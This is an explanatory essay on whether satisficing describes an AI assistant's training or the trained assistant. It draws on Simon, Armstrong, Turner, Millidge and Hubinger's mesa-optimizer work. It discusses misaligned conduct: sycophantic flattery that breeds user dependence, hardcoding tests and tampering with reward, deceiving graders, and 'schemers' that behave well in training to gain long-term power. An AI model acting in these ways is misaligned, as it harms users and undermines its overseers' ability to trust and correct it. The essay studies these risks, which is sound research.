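# Satisficing as a property of training or of the trained assistant

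## Four places where "good enough" can apply

Satisficing means accepting an option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they have little information and limited ability to calculate. Its opposite is maximizing, which means choosing the available option with the highest score. Writers on AI safety later borrowed the term because a machine that stops at "enough" looks less dangerous than one that pushes some quantity as far as it will go.

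The idea also applies to conversational assistants built on large language models. Developers train these assistants partly on a score that only approximates what the developers want. A developer who distrusts very high scores can stop rewarding increases above a threshold, for instance by requiring a reply to benefit the user by a minimum amount and giving no credit for more. This threshold applies to the training score, and it is far from clear that the finished assistant satisfices or maximizes anything when it answers a user.

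### Simon's definition

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory. Economic man knows every course of action open to him, attaches a payoff to every outcome, ranks all the payoffs consistently and works out which action leads to the highest one. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in any complex choice. He suggested a cruder scheme, in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary is the "aspiration level", a term he took from psychology.

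Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. An economist will object that 16,000 and 25,000 dollars may both be very satisfactory, but any sane seller prefers 25,000. Simon's main answer is that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers arrive one after another, and he has to accept or reject each before he sees the next. When alternatives come in sequence, the chooser can take the first satisfactory one, which can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and found that a player looking for a clearly good move needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

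Simon described the procedure in 1955 but didn't name it. He introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a *Psychological Review* article about how an organism with very modest mental abilities can survive. In *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of work on the idea, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce the 1955 model to three steps. The decision-maker first sets an aspiration level, then searches for an alternative that meets or exceeds it and takes the first one found. If none has turned up after a fixed period, the decision-maker adjusts the level and continues searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* similarly defines the strategy as considering the available options until one reaches a predefined threshold.

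Both definitions contain a threshold and a search that ends when the threshold is met. Much later work kept the threshold and dropped the search. Artinger and colleagues cite a 1968 model by the economist Karl Borch, in which a decision-maker tries to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. The decision-maker's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, equals zero below the aspiration level and one at or above it. The aspiration level defines what is good enough, but the decision-maker still picks the action with the highest expected utility.

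Conversely, a maximizing calculation can produce a threshold rule. In an appendix, Simon showed how a seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could set the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the price he can expect if he waits and sets his later acceptance prices in the best way. Suppose, with invented figures, that one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, and that he must sell by Wednesday. On Wednesday he takes whatever comes, which is 15,000 on average, so on Tuesday he should refuse anything lower than 15,000. Tuesday's offer has a one-in-two chance of meeting that price, and acceptable offers average 17,500. On Monday, the expected price from waiting is therefore half of 17,500 plus half of 15,000, or 16,250, so that is Monday's acceptance price. An onlooker would see him take the first good-enough offer, even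 though he is maximizing the expected price.

Simon doubted that real sellers do this, since it requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. He thought they start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until someone meets it. The two kinds of seller might behave very similarly for days, so observing a language model for a short time may not show which kind it resembles.

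### How an assistant learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An assistant's policy is the trained model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. The same question can get different replies because the system draws each reply at random according to those probabilities.

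Training by reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already hold a conversation, because its developers have fitted it to a great deal of text and usually to examples of good replies. This starting model is the reference policy, the point from which one measures whatever the new training changes. A round of training then runs roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a conversation and produces several replies to it.
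2. A grader assigns each reply a number. Often the grader is a second model, which the developers have fitted to human judgments about which of two replies is better. The number is the proxy score: it stands in for the real benefit to the user, which nobody can measure directly at this scale.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that replies with above-average scores become more probable and replies with below-average scores less so.

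The developers repeat this many times and then freeze the weights. Run time comes next, when the finished model answers users. In the simplest set-up, no grader scores those answers and they don't change the model.

Written compactly, with x for the conversation, y for a reply, r for the proxy score and π for the policy, a common form of the quantity that the training algorithm pushes up is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

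where E is the average over replies drawn from the current policy. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the developers choose β to make that movement cheap or expensive. Some training runs set β to zero and have no penalty at all.

The training algorithm in this procedure plainly optimizes. What the policy does afterwards is harder to describe, but *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren Millidge, 2022) draws a distinction that provides terms for it. In explicit optimization, which Millidge calls direct, a system works out a good response to a new situation on the spot by comparing candidates against some score. The standard example is a chess program that, for every move, builds a new tree of possible moves, evaluates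 the resulting positions and picks the best move. More computing time lets it search deeper.

In amortized optimization, a system learns from many problems and their good solutions a function that maps a problem directly to a solution, and it applies that function at run time. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so over enough uses the method saves computation. An amortized chess program trained on millions of games produces a move directly from the board position, whereas a searching program needs only the rules and a lot of computation. Millidge points out that even with unlimited computing power the two would differ, because the explicit optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would arrive at the best estimate of what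 solutions look like, given its training data. Hybrids are common. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned networks to suggest promising moves and estimate the value of positions, and then searched among the moves.

Millidge classes policy-gradient methods, which include the training rounds above, as amortized because they use reward only to update the policy. Whether the resulting policy itself performs explicit optimization is a separate and contested question.

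### Where the threshold can sit

In this invented case, a distressed user writes to an assistant late at night, and the assistant can reply in four ways. The numbers below are also made up, and those in the last two columns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy score | True benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plain help | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
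| Very attentive help | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flattery that breeds dependence | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The proxy score is exactly right for three of the replies but badly wrong for the fourth, which scores highest and helps the user least. The reference policy produces that reply 1% of the time. The developers decide that 0.6 is good enough, and they can use that number in four different ways.

One place is the objective, where the developers can use a capped reward. They replace the proxy score r with min(r, 0.6), so that every score above 0.6 counts as 0.6. The brush-off still scores 0.2, but the other three replies now all score 0.6, so the policy gains nothing by switching from plain help to flattery. The training algorithm is still as much of a maximizer as before. It raises the average capped score by the same procedure, and for as long, as it would have raised the uncapped one. If a policy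 still brushes off one user in fifty, its average is 0.592, and the algorithm keeps adjusting weights to bring that up to 0.6. Borch's model of bankruptcy is similar in that the threshold changes the function being maximized but not the fact that it is maximized.

The developers could instead leave the score uncapped and apply the threshold to the training run. They would test the model at intervals and stop training when its average score reaches 0.6. The reference policy already averages about 0.57 on the example, so the run would be short. In this case the development team is a satisficer in Simon's sense, because it considers successive versions of the model in order, like offers on a house, and takes the first that is good enough.

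A threshold could also operate inside the policy. At run time, the model would form a candidate reply, assess it by some internal standard, and either accept it or try another. The model itself would then be satisficing by the full definition. Neither a capped reward nor early stopping guarantees that the model does this. A policy can produce plain help without forming a second candidate, much as a person says "you're welcome" without considering alternatives.

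Finally, the threshold can belong to the deployed system around the model. A small program, the selector, draws a reply from the model, obtains its proxy score, and sends it to the user if the score is at least 0.6; otherwise it draws again. In the example, seven draws in ten would pass. The selector follows Simon's rule for the house seller almost exactly, however the model produces its replies. The developers could replace it with a selector that draws sixteen replies and returns the one with the highest score. The system would then maximize over those sixteen, though the model's weights would be unchanged.

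These choices are independent. A team can train a model on a capped reward, then deploy it with a selector that picks the reply with the highest uncapped score. The selector will then pick the flattering reply whenever it is among the samples. Or the team can train without a cap and use a selector that returns the first adequate reply. So describing an assistant as "satisficing" is incomplete without saying which part of the system the threshold applies to.

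When engineers have several measures of quality and no sensible way to add them up, they often optimize one and satisfice the rest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. For example, they might choose the most accurate classifier among those that stay within limits on false positives and running time. These limits describe how the engineers select a classifier, and nobody takes them as evidence that the classifier itself satisfices. It is much easier to mistake a training criterion for part of a conversational assistant's character, presumably because the assistant talks.

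### Armstrong's argument, and what it takes for granted

It matters which part satisfices because a well-known argument holds that satisficers do not remain satisficers. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility, under a utility function U, reaches a certain level. If U counts paperclips and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure it has built ten. A maximizer with the same U would turn whatever it could reach into more paperclips. A maximizer whose utility stopped rising at some number of paperclips would not build more for their own sake, but it might keep recounting the ones it had to become more certain of the total.

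The argument runs like this. An agent that maximizes U makes, at every decision, the choice with the highest expected U. An agent that satisfices U will sometimes choose something else. So the expected value of U is at least as high if the agent maximizes as if it satisfices:

E[U, given an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer do the planning. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be simpler, and it meets the target at least as well. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have very carefully ruled out such moves. His one exception is when other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

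Readers quickly spotted a gap. The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but an agent that takes any acceptable option has no reason to prefer that one. If staying as it is already gives it an expected utility above the threshold, it can do that instead. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the threshold, while switching would. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where this happens, and Armstrong added a pointer to it in the post.

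Sally the satisficer is on a game show, and her target is an expected 9 paperclips. The show opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Before the toss, Sally works out that as a satisficer she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected result is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so her expected result would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer to meet her target.

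The example shows that a satisficer can have a positive reason to change, but Sally has one only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If her target were 8.5, her existing habits would reach it, and if it were 9.5, she would refuse the 9 paperclips even without the switch. She must also choose move by move. An agent that settled on a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it could plan to refuse the 9 without altering itself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer. Another commenter thought that went too far, because when several strategies clear the threshold, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

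One commenter raised a different objection, that Armstrong's satisficer behaves as though its utility were min(E[U], 9), which caps the average rather than each outcome. Such an agent would accept a gamble that has a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of yielding 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips and otherwise yields nothing, because the average is 10. It seems more natural to cap each outcome before averaging, which gives E[min(U, 9)]. The gamble is then worth almost nothing, so the agent takes 9 certain paperclips instead. A maximizer of U would take the gamble, so an agent that caps each outcome has good reason not to hand control to one. Capping each outcome also removes Sally's predicament, because the prize of 10 counts as 9 and her expected result is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself.

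Armstrong replied to such objections that an agent with the cap inside its utility function is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He and the commenter who pressed him hardest ended up disagreeing only about the meaning of "satisficer". They agreed that satisficers by Armstrong's definition tend to become maximizers, and that those by the rival definition are maximizers from the start.

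The order of capping and averaging matters in practice when training assistants, because both versions occur. A capped reward caps each reply's score before averaging, as in E[min(r, 0.6)]. A team that stops training when the average score reaches 0.6 applies its threshold to E[r]. Suppose a policy gives plain help, which scores 0.7, to four distressed users in five and brushes off the fifth, which scores 0.2. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the team stops training. Under the capped reward, the same policy scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the training algorithm continues to work on the brush-offs. Armstrong's argument was about a threshold on the average, so it does not apply to a capped reward as it stands, even if one pictures the assistant as an agent that pursues that reward.

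Armstrong's argument applies only to an agent that represents the score, as Sally does when she knows what paperclips are worth to her and how many she needs. The agent also has to compare ways of deciding, not just options. Sally compares "how I will choose as a satisficer" with "how I would choose as a maximizer" and computes 8.5 for the first and 9 for the second. Finally, the agent must be able to act on the answer, either by changing itself or by building a successor. One commenter thought building a successor was the real problem, because building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often an easy way to reach a target, and the helper may continue after its maker has enough.

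The training algorithm uses the score at every step, but it cannot choose to become a different algorithm. A selector with a threshold of 0.6 compares replies with that number and has no other options. The developers do meet every condition, and a team that stopped at 0.6 this year may decide to aim for 0.9 the next. The policy, meaning the trained assistant, may or may not represent the score from its training, weigh one way of deciding against another, and be able to act on the result. That is a question of fact about the model, and the cap in its reward does not settle it.

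## The view that only training optimizes or satisfices

On the training-only view, optimizing and satisficing happen only during training. The finished policy does neither and just carries out whatever behaviour training has given it. Most of the case for this view comes from two 2022 essays, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* and Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Neither discusses satisficing, but a policy that doesn't pursue its reward can't be pursuing "enough" of it either. So if the essays are right, a cap on the reward is a fact about the training and isn't direct evidence of what the assistant aims at.

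### What an update does to a policy

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind the rounds of sampling, grading and adjusting that train an assistant. When the policy gives a reply y to a conversation x, a simple version of these methods moves the weights θ in the direction

E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)]

The first factor is the reply's score minus the average score b. The last factor is the change in the weights that would most quickly make reply y more probable. E is an average over replies the policy itself produced. The reward only multiplies changes to the policy's own behaviour.

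In the example of the distressed user, the reference policy's average score is 0.57. Plain help scores 0.13 above that average and flattery 0.38 above it, so the algorithm reinforces each flattering reply about three times as strongly as each plainly helpful one. But the policy flatters only once in a hundred replies, so a batch of twenty will usually contain no flattery, and flattery's high score then has no effect on the update.

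If the developers cap the score at 0.6, the average falls to 0.48, and the algorithm reinforces plain help, very attentive help and flattery with the same multiplier, 0.12. As brush-offs become rarer, the average rises towards 0.6 and the multiplier shrinks towards zero. The number 0.6 stays in the training program throughout, but no step writes it into the weights, which only have to make brush-offs unlikely.

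Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that the system receives and wants more of. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a person goes out for pizza, and the first bite releases reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It would strengthen a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward had also led to the bite. Similarly, if someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, the button strengthens whatever computations recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

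Sam Ringer (2022) restated the argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* by imagining training from the model's side. In his account, the model wakes with no memories, acts for a while and loses consciousness, then wakes again slightly altered and still with no memories. It never receives anything. Ringer compares this with asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from the ones that do, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command.

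### Selecting for something and pursuing it

Turner argues that selecting for something, such as high reward, doesn't imply getting a system that pursues it. Many people who accept the preceding points would still expect reward-seeking policies because training selects for high reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans generally try to maximize inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, because evolution selected them for it.

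Ringer also explains why the inference fails. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object. Selecting for reward then also selects, equally strongly, for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. In general, training selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. He illustrates this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues using the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right.

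A more recent essay, *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), applies the distinction beyond machine learning. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic and a hacker who breaks into a secure system both get past a defence, but only the hacker predicts what will work. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023) adds a reason to expect training to produce systems that, like the bacteria, don't choose actions by predicting their results. Training can score actions by their actual results, whereas an agent that chooses actions for their results has to predict those results, which is much harder.

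Some readers of the 2026 essay doubted that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is selection, since it has no population of candidates to cull. Others answered that each step in effect selects one small change from all the possible ones. Turner's logical point holds either way, because a single counterexample refutes "selected for X, therefore pursues X". But evolution is then weak evidence about how often the inference fails for neural networks.

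One commenter on Turner's essay raised a more serious difficulty. Reward and its correlates may coincide perfectly in a simple game, but they are less likely to in an assistant's training. If human raters supply the reward, the assistant can almost always earn slightly more of it by working out what will please them than by working out what will help. Over many updates, these small differences would favour a policy that tracks reward. Another commenter replied that training does not always favour the policy with slightly more reward, because other pressures, such as penalties for certain kinds of solution, can outweigh a small advantage. Turner has shown that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but whether it happens depends on the details of training. He said that an agent can have reward as its target and that he couldn't rule out agents that value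 it strongly.

### Why the convergence theorems don't settle it

Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner. They give conditions under which a learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible. In value iteration, for instance, the algorithm keeps a table of estimated values for every state of the world. A state with a huge reward raises the estimates of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, and so on until the numbers settle. The agent then always moves towards the highest value.

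Turner objects that real training doesn't meet the conditions. If it did, he says, your own learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. The high value of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back through the table until you set off to get it. People avoid this because they never try the drug, and often because they foresee what it would do to them. An AI that tried every action at least once in the physical world would soon destroy itself.

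A conversational assistant can try out a sentence without destroying itself, but it can't try every sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible sequences of a hundred pieces. Training samples a negligible fraction of them, mostly ones that are already likely under the reference policy, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The trained policy may still come close to the maximum on the conversations it was trained on, because a good network can generalize from few samples.

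To say what he was denying, Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In the pizza example, such an agent would rather receive the reward without eating than eat without receiving the reward. It need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. The definition is behavioural, and it leaves room for a policy that pursues something other than reward. Turner's trash robot has such a goal. He thought it would leave the button alone partly because a clever robot would foresee turning into a button-presser that no longer cleaned up.

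So the 2022 essay supports only half of the training-only view. It gives good reason to doubt that a policy adopts the score, or a threshold on the score, as its own aim, but no reason to doubt that the policy has aims. Turner later moved closer to the full view. In a retrospective comment, he wrote that he no longer expected policy networks to be agents in their own right, and that the most important systems would be language models with tools and supporting software. He also described questioning Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who by Turner's account had told a workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers. A commenter wondered whether the two actually disagreed, since Bengio might have meant that training aims at reward, and Turner that the policy does not when it runs. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the policies.

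### Solving one problem or fitting many

Millidge's argument is about computation and hardly depends on what anyone means by a goal. His own equations use the notation of Bayesian statistics, but a commenter suggested a simpler form, which looks like this when adapted to replies and scores. An explicit optimizer takes the one conversation x in front of it and solves

y* = argmax<sub>y</sub> r(x, y)

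which means that it finds the reply y with the highest score. An amortized optimizer does its work beforehand, over a large set D of problems and good answers:

φ* = argmin<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>(x, y*) ∼ D</sub>[L(y*, f<sub>φ</sub>(x))]

Here f<sub>φ</sub> is a function, such as a neural network, with adjustable numbers φ, and L measures how far its answer is from the good one. When a new conversation arrives, the search over φ has already finished, and the system just computes f<sub>φ*</sub>(x). That computation doesn't involve the score r or any threshold.

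Specialists used these terms before AI safety researchers did. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) describes methods that learn to predict solutions from the structure shared by similar problems, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem afresh. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piche and colleagues (2021) class policy networks trained with a KL penalty as amortized, because training optimizes the network's parameters without finding the best distribution over actions for each situation. They warn that mapping situations directly to action distributions in this way can produce worse policies. They study continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, but many assistants are trained with the same sort of penalty.

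The second formula fits reinforcement learning only loosely, since there is no list of ideal replies for the assistant to learn from. Millidge explains that policy-gradient methods instead estimate which way to adjust the network, without computing the solution. The estimates are noisy, and in practice the policy learns from its own better attempts.

Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimizer would differ even with unlimited computing power. The example is asking a much better successor of GPT for a textbook from 2100 on how to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An explicit optimizer with a reliable test for such textbooks could in principle search until it found one. With more computing power, the language model would instead get better at estimating what text like its training data contains. That data has no textbooks from 2100, only people's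 guesses about what one might say, so even a perfect model would produce an excellent guess of the same kind.

Millidge argues that a planner with enough computation can do something completely unlike anything it has done before. An amortized system in a new situation can only generalize from old ones, so he expects it to stay close to its past behaviour. More computing power mostly makes it a more accurate model of the same data, with sharply diminishing returns. He concludes that if unsafe behaviour is rare in that data, a more accurate model should be safer, and the main danger is that the network generalizes wrongly.

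A commenter pointed out that this assumes a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, developers would use extra computing power to gather more experience for the policy. A policy that explores widely enough will come across the bad solutions a planner would have found, and it will learn them if they score well. This seems right, and the example of the distressed user shows how it could happen. Flattery starts at one reply in a hundred, but a long run on the uncapped score will sample it often enough to reinforce it, and flattery then becomes the policy's past behaviour. A cap would help here even if the policy has no representation of it.

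### Millidge's concessions

Millidge expects the first machines with general human-level ability to be hybrids that rely mostly on amortization, though he calls himself highly uncertain. In his account, people are hybrids too, acting on habit when a task is familiar or they are tired, and planning when something is new and matters enough. Existing programs combine the two methods in a fixed way, whereas people switch between them as needed.

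He also allows that a language model can do some explicit optimization by writing. He sees a very basic form of planning when a prompt gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. Each word-piece the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text can hold intermediate results. In 2022 this was mainly a prompting technique. Developers now routinely train assistants to reason at length before they reply, so his concession covers much more of what assistants do.

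Finally, he concedes that training might build an explicit optimizer inside the network, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem. He thought this would be difficult for the networks of the time. A single pass through such a network has a fixed number of steps and no loops, which leaves little room for a branching search. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture an optimizer needs. Another noted that goal-directed behaviour doesn't prove that a network is searching, since enough training could produce rules of thumb with the same effect. Some chess networks, for instance, play strongly without any search program.

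Given these concessions, Millidge can say that most of what an assistant does at run time is amortized, but he can't infer from the training method alone that all of it is.

### Turner's revision

By 2025, language models were cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. A model asked to write a function would sometimes hardcode the answers to the tests instead. In December 2025, he answered that "reward hacking", the usual name for this, covers two things. In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it or searching for the input that its reward model rates highest. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. Turner considers nearly everything observed so far to be specification gaming, which his 2022 essay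 was not about.

Turner has withdrawn one argument he made in 2022, that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the system would have no concept of reward and so no thoughts about it to strengthen. That may be true of a child, but a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so those thoughts could be present from the first update. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward and then come to see itself as a clever AI.

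This is a large concession, because the pizza and trash examples both depend on what the learner happens to be thinking about when the reward arrives. That leaves a mechanism that could strengthen either kind of thought, and a prediction that the reward-focused kind won't come to dominate on its own.

Turner set out what would prove that prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system had to choose between increasing its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without increasing the signal, and chose the first more than 70% of the time across diverse contexts. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of how to do it. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever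 assigns the reward. Disproving a second prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from imitating stories about misbehaving AI, such as a replication with a model that was never trained on text about AI.

The requirement about the signal narrows the 2022 definition. Under that definition, an assistant that reliably flattered people instead of helping them, because flattery scored better, would arguably be a reward optimizer. Under the new criteria it is probably gaming a specification, although one could also describe flattery as a way of deceiving the grader. Turner admits that nobody has a reliable test of why a model does what it does. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward, but it may also be using a loose phrase for doing well or repeating how AIs talk in its training data. He counts an Anthropic experiment on reward tampering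 as evidence for his view. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a way to measure reward-seeking.

### Harm without a goal

A critic can accept all of this and still ask why it matters. A policy that has learned to flatter lonely people until they depend on it will do so whether or not it compares replies by a score. One of Millidge's commenters objected to the suggestion that amortized systems are more benign because they "just" model a distribution, since one can describe any behaviour as a distribution to be modelled. Ringer accepts that training can reinforce deception even in a policy that does not seek reward. If human raters approve of replies they would reject if they knew more, training makes such replies more common.

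Proponents of this view reply that the mechanism affects which harms to expect and what to do about them. An assistant that has learned to flatter will repeat and vary what worked in training. An assistant that searched for whatever its grader rated highest could also find tricks that never occurred in training, and it would find more of them with more time to think. Preventing harm from the searching assistant depends almost entirely on getting the score right. For the assistant that learned to flatter, Millidge says that the choice of training data matters as well, and Turner would have developers ask which habits of thought each reward strengthens rather than look for a score that is safe to maximize.

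That answers the objection that the distinction makes no practical difference, but it doesn't make amortized systems safe. Millidge's claim that they are "likely much safer overall" also depends on training not having already reinforced the harmful behaviour, and the flattering assistant's training did reinforce its flattery.

### What happens to Armstrong's argument

Sally the satisficer became a maximizer because she compared two ways of choosing and saw that one of them met her target. If the training-only view is correct, a trained assistant does nothing like this. Its policy has no target of 0.6 to fall short of, and it doesn't compare itself with a maximizer. An assistant trained on a capped reward therefore has no incentive to become a maximizer, but it isn't a satisficer either.

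Any drift towards maximizing must then come from further training or from outside the policy. Developers can raise or remove the cap, and the next round of updates will start to reinforce flattery more than plain help. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) points out that the people who build these systems pursue high scores. Engineers can also add a selector that picks the highest-scoring reply. One of Millidge's commenters expected something similar, with people building explicit optimizers on top of amortized models.

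## The view that training can produce a policy that optimizes

The learned-optimizer view holds that training can produce a policy that pursues a goal or a score of its own at run time. Millidge conceded that training might build an explicit optimizer inside a network. If it does, "maximizing" and "satisficing" could describe the assistant itself as well as the procedure that trained it.

### Optimizers that training creates

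*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

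A training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The objective the network uses to score candidates in its own search is called the mesa-objective. Developers choose only the training objective. The mesa-objective is one that happened to produce good results in training. Once the weights are frozen, the network's output no longer depends on the training objective. So even if an assistant trained on a capped reward does search for good replies, its search need not use the developers' threshold of 0.6, or any threshold.

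Turner used evolution to argue that selection for something doesn't produce a system that pursues it, while Hubinger and colleagues use it to show that selection can produce a system that pursues some goal. Plants carry out responses that evolution selected, whereas humans make plans, often for goals unrelated to spreading their genes. They warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny and offer it partly as proof that selection can produce such a system.

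### Why training might favour search

The main argument is that variety in the situations a network faces favors search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can use them to tune habits finely, or the network can use them at run time to choose an action. Habits must work in every situation, while a run-time search only has to deal with the current one.

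The paper turns this into a small model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, and it takes f(x) of them to build a network that can contribute x bits of search at run time. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each situation gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as building it takes fewer than N bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x<sup>2</sup>. With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and the network is almost all habit. With twenty kinds, the best x is 10, but the search only raises the total from 500 bits to 505. With two hundred kinds, the best x is 100, so all of the training goes into building the search, and the total doubles from 50 bits to 100.

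The enormous variety of an assistant's conversations favours search less than it seems to, because N counts only situations that need entirely different policies. The same habits, such as answering the question and being polite, are rewarded in many conversations. The argument is probably stronger for hard programming and mathematics, where what solved one problem often fails on the next.

A second reason training might produce an optimizer is compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a method of search can be much simpler to store than the answers it finds. A general method for solving mazes, for example, takes much less space than a list of every turn through a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a learner with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might acquire the general method even if it trained on only one maze. A table of memorized responses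 can never be an optimizer, but no table could hold an answer for every possible conversation. An assistant therefore has to learn something more general, though that could be a set of rules of thumb.

According to the paper, tasks that involve people are also likely to encourage search. Predicting what people will do often means predicting how they will choose among options, and a network that can do this may use the same mechanism to choose its own output. Language models learn from human writing, so this applies to them directly.

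Other considerations make learned search less likely. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train a typical model than to run it, which favours doing the work during training rather than searching at run time. Gradient descent also changes a network gradually, so training may never produce a complete search if a partial one is useless. However, the paper says that storing intermediate results makes search easier, and assistants that write out their reasoning before they answer can now do this. Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions for learned optimization "very poorly understood", and nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer to test networks against.

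A cap on the reward should weaken the pressure towards search without removing it. Getting every reply to 0.6 normally takes fewer bits than getting every reply to 0.9. For the distressed user, a habit of giving plain help is enough. But if no habit reaches 0.6 on a difficult task, the policy still gains from searching for an answer as it replies.

### Which motivations survive training

If training does produce a policy with aims, it is a further question what those aims are. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to think about this. It treats an AI's behaviour as the work of competing "cognitive patterns", and asks which patterns choose actions that cause training to keep them. The model represents this as a causal graph. In the case of an assistant, the main path looks roughly like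 this:

reply → grader's score → reinforcement → influence in deployment → later effects on the world

A motivation can aim at any point on the path. Mallen develops the idea in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which describes three families of motivation that could all do as well as possible in training:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the path, such as a high score.
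- Schemers want something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and behave well in training because that gets them deployed.
- Kludges are bundles of motivations aimed at earlier points, such as telling users what they like to hear, that add up to high-scoring behaviour.

Reward depends on behaviour, so training can't distinguish between motivations that lead to the same behaviour. For instance, all three families would cheat on a test if cheating were rewarded. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out more generally that several kinds of action can earn the same reward, and that even more motivations could produce any given set of actions.

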